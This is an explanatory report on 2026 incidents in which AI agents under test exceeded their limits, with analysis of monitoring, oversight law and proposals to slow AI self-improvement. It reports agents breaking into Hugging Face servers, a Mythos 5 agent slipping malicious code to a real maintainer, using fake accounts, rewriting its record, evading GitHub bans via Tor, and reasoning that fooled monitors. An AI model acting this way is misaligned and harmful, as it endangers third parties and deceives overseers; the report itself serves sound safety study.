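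Almost 250 hours passed between the first recovered action and OpenAI's July 19 alert, about 500 times the new half-hour limit. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place within that period. Cutting the delay from ten days to half an hour matters far more than whether 80 or 160 actions fit into that half hour.

The new limit also depends on someone responding. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end a test if staff do not respond within a short time, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Ending a test is usually safe, unlike halting an agent halfway through moving a database. But an agent that has reached another company's servers may leave a program there that keeps running after the test ends.

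### The loop, the training and the missing safeguards

The agents could not have planned the whole attack beforehand, because they had to find each set of credentials before they could see what it opened and choose the next step. A model that only gave advice could have suggested breaking into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to carry out the thousands of attempts. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's view that AI agents sharply increase how many paths an attacker can test and how quickly the attacker can replace one that fails.

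The closed loop was therefore necessary for the intrusion, but OpenAI's later tests show that it was not enough. When OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks in the harness of its public products, with the usual instructions, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell about a hundredfold, even though agents in those products still act on the results of their own actions.

A reduction of that size can have an even larger effect on a group's chance of success. If only 12 agents look for a way in, instead of the 1,200 in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of them makes any given discovery is 11 per cent, and the chance that the group makes all three falls from near certainty to about 0.15 per cent. The protection weakens as the number of agents grows. If OpenAI ran a hundred times as many, about 1,200 would again be looking for a way in.

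Training helps explain why the agents looked for forbidden routes. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. This is a slower feedback loop, in which rewards for successful workarounds change the weights of later agents. This explanation fits the agents' behaviour in July, but OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the tendency was not unique to the research model.

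The lack of monitoring let the agents continue for longer. Before July, OpenAI already checked the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the runs on which OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

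These estimates come from OpenAI alone, because Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess the safeguards. OpenAI made them after learning what had happened and improving its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. The estimate of an earlier alarm also doesn't cover how staff would have responded. On June 27 they had an alarm and a correct account of its source, but let the run continue.

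Of these causes, the lack of safeguards has the strongest evidence, because the choice of harness and instructions is the only one anyone has varied in an experiment. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how the same models would behave in OpenAI's products, but a better one to capability tests, in which developers deliberately remove safeguards from their strongest models and rely on containment and on people ready to stop the run.

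OpenAI's other changes reflect a mix of explanations for the intrusion. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, which should remove feedback paths like the shared store. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. Blocking a route leaves an agent's target unchanged, like pulling on the rope in the cruise control example, whereas rewarding the agent for stopping at an impossible task changes the target.

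## The July 2026 UK test in which an agent answered a person's objections

The agents that broke into Hugging Face encountered human decisions mostly as technical faults, such as a login that stopped working. Later that month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, a person explicitly told an agent that its code was malicious. The agent changed the code and argued back.

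UK AISI was measuring how well models can attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a "cyber range", a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

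### How the agent replied

Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found chance matches to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would install the next version of a program one of them maintained, and that malicious code in that version would give it a way in. It then offered the maintainer a plausible bug fix with such code hidden inside.

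The first objection came from a bystander, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He publicly warned the maintainer that the proposed change would install malware. The agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the recorded history of the change and described the malicious part as an accidental leftover from private testing. It kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the code and found it safe. AISI reports that it also considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer never accepted the code and eventually closed the request.

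Demir's warning was an observation to the agent, much like a failed test. The warning identified the fault, so the agent also learned what to change.

The agent's replies in turn affected Demir's judgement. He did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Claude to help him evaluate it, which gave him evidence that the agent could not rewrite. The check carried some risk because it briefly let the agent run commands in that environment, but the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials.

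### Objections as commands and as information

An objection can work as a command, which rules an action out, or as information about an obstacle, which changes the estimate of whether the action will succeed. Let p be the chance that one more attempt succeeds, V the value of success and c the cost of trying. An agent that uses objections only as information continues as long as

p × V > c

Suppose that V is 100, c is 1 and an objection cuts p from 30 to 5 per cent. Another attempt still has an expected value of 5, which is more than c, so the agent continues. It would stop only if p fell below 1 per cent. An objection that explains what is wrong may even raise p, because the agent can fix the fault. An agent that treats the objection as a command would obey it whatever the value of p. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 calculates this way, but the rule explains why a sound objection may fail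 to stop an agent that has understood it.

Whether an objection works as a command depends partly on the agent's training and partly on whether the person can stop the agent's actions without its cooperation.

| Who intervened | What they could stop themselves | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | Nothing | The agent altered its record and argued |
| The maintainer | Acceptance of the code | The code never entered the program |
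| GitHub, the site hosting the program, in another run | The agent's account | The agent appealed against the suspension, posing as a human |
| AISI | Every run | The activity ended |

The maintainer had power over only one of the agent's routes. The agent had also hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them, and it was sending messages under false names.

Training an agent to obey every objection would be a poor solution, because any stranger could then halt its work. OpenAI's plan to make models distrust instructions from unauthorised sources would not have helped here, since Demir had no authority over the agent. His objection mattered because the agent was about to harm other people. An agent therefore needs to treat some objections as binding even when they come from someone with no right to give it orders.

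### Replaying the attack with better information

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested what information would have stopped the agent. During long runs, the harness periodically replaces the older part of the context with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and applied up to 16 edits to it, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

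They tested Mythos 5 at nine levels, from no edits to 16, with 25 runs at each level. At each level they also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits. A run counted as continuing if the model either prepared an attack or carried one out.

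When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The facts alone had made no difference to what the model did, so this is the clearest evidence that the distinction between information and commands matters in practice. Three failures is still a lot for an explicit order, and with so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 per cent.

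The order appeared in the agent's own summary rather than in a user message, where instructions normally appear, and the rest of the summary still described an attack in progress. A direct instruction might have worked better. The replays also included no live objection, so they cannot show how the model would have treated the same words from Demir or the maintainer. Across the ten models in this part of the study, those that stopped attacking typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

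### What the agent said and what it did

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

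Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A direct question may also bring up a point the model would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Either way, a supervisor who paused Mythos 5 to ask whether the attack was acceptable could have received the right answer and then watched it carry on.

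### Whether the agent believed the people were real

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the setting as real and sometimes as part of the test. If it believed the maintainer was a simulated character, the attack looks more like the result of a factual mistake than of a willingness to harm someone.

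The replays make a simple mistake a less likely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored the conclusion that he was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was himself an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued in a circle, reasoning that the test must have a solution and the other routes seemed closed, so the maintainer had to be part of the test.

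In about 2 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited its own posts on the project as evidence. A player makes the same mistake in the prize-or-frog game by treating its own choice of box as a sign of where the prize is. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 edits in place. Its new observations do not explain this, because in 18 of the 25 runs a second model judged them to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test, and in only one run evidence for a link.

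Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allowed the model to finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check. Their evidence about the model's beliefs comes from its written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its actions. But even if the original agent held a false belief, the replays suggest that correcting it would not have been enough.

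Such reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that monitor an agent. In a separate test for Anthropic, Mythos 5 reasoned that one of its planned actions would be a real attack, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning presented it as harmless.

### Results for newer models

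AISI built 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each, an agent had already failed many times by legitimate means. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
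| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low attack rate does not always mean that a model accepted the limits of its task. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not go through with the attack. Under the rule above, these three models stopped because p was too low, so they might attack more often if attacking became easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in about three-quarters of its runs, so its rate may be an underestimate.

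Anthropic's later models may have improved because they became better at respecting limits, or because they became better at recognising a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the later models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its figure of 32 per cent may not carry over to real targets.

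Anthropic published its own analysis in October, on the same day as AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 exceeded its task in ways that affected real people or organisations. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. AISI's data cannot settle this, because the models that attacked least were also the most likely to suspect a test.

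### What stopped the agent and what had let it start

The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the program, but the run continued until AISI ended it. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

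The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so detecting it took far longer than the shutdown, as it had at OpenAI. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time and no way to block individual actions.

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them which uses were forbidden. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, including the two most serious, it gave the agents the wrong prompt, which prohibited the intended way into the network. This made the task look impossible by legitimate means, as many of the ExploitGym tasks did to OpenAI's agents. The error cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some behaved the same way with correct instructions.

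As with OpenAI's shared store, ending a run did not remove what the agent had left on GitHub. Agents in other runs had already found and used accounts and instructions there. AISI worked with GitHub to remove these.

### Early loss of control or a warning from a test

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates loss of control over AI on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental failure of the means of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. An incident reaches that level when it spreads from a test environment to live systems and several warning signs point to the same kind of behaviour, in this case acquiring resources without authorisation. IST considers the UK case the most worrying because it combined technical attacks with the manipulation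 of people.

AISI was more cautious about its own findings, noting that it had seen only a few events under unusually permissive conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It also stressed that the agents had not escaped their test environment, since their internet access was deliberate. Even so, it had never before seen an agent deceive real people this seriously without being prompted to.

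These views are largely compatible, because IST's scale depends on where an incident's effects fall and AISI's caution concerns how often such incidents occur. They conflict where IST says the behaviour appeared in deployment as well as in testing. The UK case affected real systems and people, but every agent was under test. AISI's later simulations make it harder to dismiss the incident as an isolated accident, although they too covered only cyber challenges.

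The phrase "loss of control" also covers both being unable to stop an agent and not knowing that it needs to be stopped. Only the second happened in this case. AISI could stop the agents throughout, and none of them attacked its systems or tried to break out of the sandbox, but for about three days it did not know that there was anything to stop. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. A block would work as a command regardless of the agent's training, provided that the monitoring system identifies the action as harmful.

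## Proposals to keep AI to advice or to slow the loop

AISI's planned monitoring would add a check to one organisation's tests. Other proposals would cover whole classes of AI system, either by limiting them to giving advice or by slowing the loop between their actions and later decisions. Many supporters of these proposals fear that people could permanently lose control of a very capable system, which would be worse than the incidents of 2026.

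### From a closed loop to a catastrophe

Worley's 2024 post, which argued for limits on closed-loop AI, makes the case in the terms of control theory. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A closed-loop system can observe the results of its actions and change its behaviour to get better results.
2. An open-loop system cannot do this, so it gets better only when something outside it, usually a person, improves it.
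3. Whenever a person has to improve a system, that person has an occasion to judge whether it does what people want.
4. A closed-loop system can improve without a person, so people may lose those occasions.
5. Without them, people are less likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Worley's example is a machine that makes paperclips. In an open loop, it makes them at the same rate until an engineer adjusts it. In a closed loop, it can measure its own output and adjust itself.

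The first premise often holds, as in the Django repair, though feedback can also make results worse, as in the running-total task.

The word "improve" can also refer to either a better result on one task or a lasting gain in capability. An agent that corrects a failed patch normally achieves only the first. The argument is most worrying for systems whose gains last, such as agents that write the code for training their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes present agents as able to run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places "closing the loop", when agents build and train models themselves, at an unspecified future date.

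An open-loop system needs a person to make it better but can do great damage without one, as Knight Capital's router did.

Giving people occasions to judge helps only if they judge well. The testers who supervised Claude Code refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. If ten such people independently judged a dangerous change, and any one of them could block it, its chance of getting through would be 0.864¹⁰, or about 23 per cent. Weak checks can therefore combine into a fairly strong one, which supports Worley. The calculation fails if the same tired person makes all ten judgements, because they would not be independent.

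Closing the loop removes these occasions only when people let the agent run without approval, which they often do because waiting takes time.

### What else a catastrophe requires

A thermostat can run for years without anyone judging its decisions, and nothing terrible happens. Anyone who argues that losing chances for human judgment leads to catastrophe must also assume that the system pursues a harmful goal, that it can affect enough of the world to do great damage, and that nobody can stop it in time.

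Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give two main reasons to expect AI agents to have harmful goals. The first is goal misspecification, in which developers specify a goal badly because nobody can write down every case in which an action would be unacceptable. The paper compares this to a law with loopholes. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a different goal, which shows only after release.

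They also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, since both help it achieve that goal. If so, a harmful goal would make wide access and a failed shutdown more likely. As an invented example, if a harmful goal, wide access and a failed shutdown each have a 10 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. If a harmful goal raises the chance of each of the other two to 50 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent, or 25 times as high.

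The 2026 incidents support some of these assumptions more than others. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, but staff at both OpenAI and AISI could end the runs once they decided to. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. How much caution is justified, given its drawbacks, depends on the proposal.

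### Restricting AI that improves AI

Worley proposed restricting the right to build AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that involves a person. The restriction would probably be a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AI. Worley guessed that this might make people 20 per cent safer.

The case for these limits is strongest for AI that trains other AI. A flaw in a model that builds its successor could pass into every later model, whereas a coding agent's mistake affects one project. Each successor might also be better at hiding the flaw from its human checkers.

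Reynolds pointed out in a comment on Worley's post that the restriction would cover self-driving cars, aircraft and heating systems if it applied to all closed loops. Another reader objected that the proposal makes AI safer mainly by crippling what it can do. Worley agreed with that description, but replied that most AI safety policies work this way and that governments might choose to give up some capability. Worley also suggested that, instead of a ban, developers could minimise the feedback that an AI system can respond to. For example, a model with no memory between sessions has less feedback to respond to.

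A rule limited to self-improvement would still have to define which activities it covers. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes a wide range of them in an essay that Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. AI companies have for years used models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Requiring "a human in the loop" would not draw a clear line between these, because a company could comply by employing someone to approve every change. The rule would have to specify what that person must understand and be free to refuse.

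### Why agents might outcompete advice

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known case against relying on systems that only advise. He argues that such systems will lose to agents on both speed and intelligence.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a person's step takes a share h of the total time and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

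1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

This never exceeds 1/h, however large s becomes. If an AI system takes 54 minutes to do a job and a person then needs 6 minutes to check it, h is 0.1.

| Speed of the AI system | AI's minutes | Person's minutes | Total | Gain in output from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 6 | 60 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 5.4 | 6 | 11.4 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 0.54 | 6 | 6.54 | 12.1 times |

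With the check, the process can run at most ten times as fast as it did at the start. The last column, which matters more for competition, shows that a company gains little at first by dropping the check, but gains more as the AI system gets faster, even though the person has not slowed down.

People can also become a source of errors. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. Strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Players could find out whether they were helping because every chess game has a clear result, but someone who approves or refuses an agent's actions rarely finds out which refusals prevented harm.

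The calculation assumes that every job waits for its own check. If a person checks only one job in fifty, checking adds an average of 0.12 minutes per job, and removing the checks from the fastest process raises output by only about 22 per cent. Checking a sample therefore keeps most of the speed, but somebody or something has to pick the right jobs to check. Gwern acknowledges that law and the fear of rare disasters can also keep people in a process, but the pressure to remove them remains.

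The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better when it can choose what to do. It can select the most useful data, spend more computation on hard questions and design its own experiments. Suppose that a researcher has 100 measurements with which to estimate the difference between two quantities. Single measurements of one have a standard deviation of 9, and those of the other a standard deviation of 1. An even split gives the estimated difference a variance of

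81/50 + 1/50 = 1.64

Taking 90 measurements of the noisier quantity and 10 of the other gives

81/90 + 1/10 = 1.00

An even split would need 164 measurements to do as well. A researcher who does not know which quantity is noisier can find out from early results and change the plan. Gwern cites gains of 50 per cent or more from such designs.

Many of the choices on Gwern's list affect only the system itself. For example, attention mechanisms let a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input, but they don't let it send an email or run a command. A developer could allow such choices and still leave every outside action to people. Gwern's argument is stronger for knowledge that comes only from acting, such as whether a drug works or a repair holds. Even then, a system can propose the experiment, as Karnofsky said of the tool, but it must wait for someone to carry it out.

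One reply to Gwern is that agency adds little to intelligence because most of a model's ability comes from predicting fixed data. On this view, turning a language model into a chatbot or an agent takes only a small addition. Models of the GPT-3.5 generation fitted this description well, since prediction took about 99.9 per cent of the computation used to build them, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their ability came from prediction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after this initial training, although more computation for initial training still helps. Some of those techniques use the results of actions, but others just give a model longer to reason, so the trend supports Gwern only in part.

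### Systems built to predict and explain

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One component generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is under those theories. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, check agents' actions, and study how to build more capable AI safely.

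A system that only predicts could still influence events, since people act on its answers. Training could reward it for doing so, as with the exaggerated default forecasts in the lending example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals with this through "consequence-invariant" training, in which the real effects of a prediction never feed back into the training signal. This also bars developers from choosing between versions of the model by comparing their errors after release. The system can still forecast what its own answers would cause, but training does not reward it for causing anything.

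The forecaster could also answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on the world, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. This removes the incentive to manipulate people but can make its answers less useful. In the traffic example, the forecaster would correctly predict that road B will be faster if nobody acts on the forecast, but road B would jam if all 1,000 drivers then took it.

The mathematics describes training that has reached its best possible result, which real training only approaches. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves open whether a model could pass through a dangerous stage during training. Cost is another difficulty, because the long-term plan trains the system from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design depart significantly from the standard way of training leading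 models. A company that took this approach would give up methods that already work well commercially.

Part of the answer to Gwern's competition argument is that people could use both kinds of system. An agent would propose an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Scientist AI would estimate its benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent carried it out. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this arrangement and adds independent verification and controls elsewhere in the system. The agent would keep most of its speed because it would not have to wait for a person.

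The loop is then closed again, and safety depends on how good the estimates are and how much risk people allow. A system might permit any action with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions at that limit and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The limit would have to cover the whole run, including steps that look harmless individually but are dangerous together.

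### When the best advice is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so for many goals the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It might happen as a side effect, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool so often that they carry out whatever it recommends.

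A commenter objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. The basic argument depends only on a search for the most effective plan and a user who follows the result, so the tool need not have a desire, despite the post's title.

The user's decision remains a safeguard when the plan is short and clear, but it protects less when the plan is long and its important consequence is hard to see. A Scientist AI estimates probabilities rather than searching for the best plan, but a user who asks it to compare a thousand plans and then takes the highest-scoring one has done much the same search.

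Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change could happen with far weaker systems than Armstrong had in mind. A user who lets one harmless command run without approval saves a few seconds and has little reason to refuse the next one.

### Three places to put control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* helps explain why designs may drift in this direction. It compares three designs by whether people, software or the model controls planning, memory, permissions and stopping.

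| Design | Who or what holds most of the control | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services, such as Scientist AI | People and institutions | Useful planning and checking without independent action | Influence through bad or persuasive advice |
| "Cartesian agents", such as most current agents | The model and the software around it | Developers can add tools, limits and records easily | Sensitive to small changes in the software; errors build up over long tasks |
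| Integrated agents | The model | Better recovery from disturbances, through learning from its own actions | Harder to inspect or restrict from outside |

Cartesian agents keep the model separate from the software, so every action has to pass from the model to the software in a form the software can read. This gives people places to intervene. It also limits the agent, because anything the model needs to know about its own situation has to fit into text.

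Current agents are moving toward the integrated design. When developers train a model on the results of using tools, the model learns when to retry, what to remember and when to stop, decisions that programmers used to write as rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it, and that it will reduce outside control even as performance improves. There would be less pressure to integrate if agents became reliable on long tasks while the software kept making these decisions. Another drawback of integrated designs is that they need a great deal of experience from varied and realistic environments.

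### A slow model above a fast controller

Engineers who put language models into physical systems face the same choice, but they can often prove that part of the system is safe. *Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends using the model as a slow supervisor that only adjusts the targets and limits of a fast conventional controller with proven properties. If a request to the model fails, the controller keeps using its last settings.

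A safety filter checks each command first. Engineers define a set of safe states, and the filter changes the command as little as possible to keep the system within that set. Suppose that a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and that a stationary obstacle lies ahead. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which the car can stop over a distance d is

v = √(2 × 6 × d)

At 50 metres the limit is 24.5 metres per second, or 88 km/h. If the model sets a target of 110 km/h, the filter lowers it to 88. At 20 metres the limit is 56 km/h. The fast controller keeps recalculating the limit, so a late or bad instruction from the model does not cause a collision.

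Such guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. In one system, a language model writes code for industrial controllers before they run, so engineers can verify the code with ordinary methods. The robot system SayCan lets a model plan but checks whether each step is feasible. The robot system RT-2 produces movements directly from a model and has essentially no formal guarantee. Even for the supervisor design, *Large Language Models in the Loop* offers its stability result as a template rather than a theorem. Few engineers have proved that a particular system meets the template's conditions, and the survey calls this lack of proofs the field's central open problem.

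Gwern's speed objection has less force here, because the fast loop does not wait for a person or the model. But the design only works for tasks that have a proven controller, which excludes most of what AI agents do. An engineer can write a formula for a safe distance between a car and an obstacle, but nobody has a comparable formula for keeping a software project safe. A sandbox is a crude substitute, because it limits where an agent may act but does not evaluate what it does there. The filter also cannot correct a bad target within the permitted range, so a car that keeps a safe distance may still drive to the wrong town.

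### The right to override and stop

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 27, 2026). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and ignore, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

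That last condition addresses a problem that a simple off switch does not, such as an agent stopping halfway through moving a database. Providers would have to design a safe stopping point in advance. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so systems can remain fast. The oversight must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

The requirement is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Two reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently accepted 86 per cent of wrong matches, the rate at which Claude Code's testers approved dangerous commands, both would accept 74 per cent of them. Reviewers who see the same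 image and confidence score may also make the same mistake.

The law also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system, but awareness may not be enough. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were warned that the supplied checks were limited, and they still missed most of the hidden defects. Article 14 secures overseers' ability to intervene but cannot ensure that they will see a reason to.

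These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law demands too much and that the postponement only delays the problem. A system's risk classification depends mainly on its use, so an agent does not fall under Article 14 just because it runs in a closed loop.

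### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei proposes a delay between generations of models rather than between single actions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for a law. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period.

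Delay can make a correcting loop unstable, as in the earlier example of the late error signal. AI that helps to build better AI forms a loop that amplifies itself, and there a delay slows the growth. Suppose that research runs s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and that the company must use the old one for the first w days. If building the next model would take longer than w days even at the old speed, the wait delays it by

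w × (1 − 1/s)

The company loses only part of the waiting period, because its research continues with the old model.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 6.8 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 25 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 60 days |

Unlike most fixed restrictions, the wait therefore slows research more the more a new model would speed it up, which is also when people most need time to examine the model.

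Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, used a much more detailed model. It projects that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait covers every small improvement. If it covered only large ones, a company might avoid it by dividing a large improvement into several small ones.

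Extra time is useful only if people learn from it and can act on what they learn. Amodei's other principles include risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees. The government could block a model's training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Without that power, the staff might find a problem in their tests and go ahead anyway when the period ended.

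Anthropic has begun a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. In Lifland's model, postponing this training while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

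Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations might separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total 84 days and the actual delay would be shorter. Häggström wants AI developers to stop. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because making very advanced AI safe may take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

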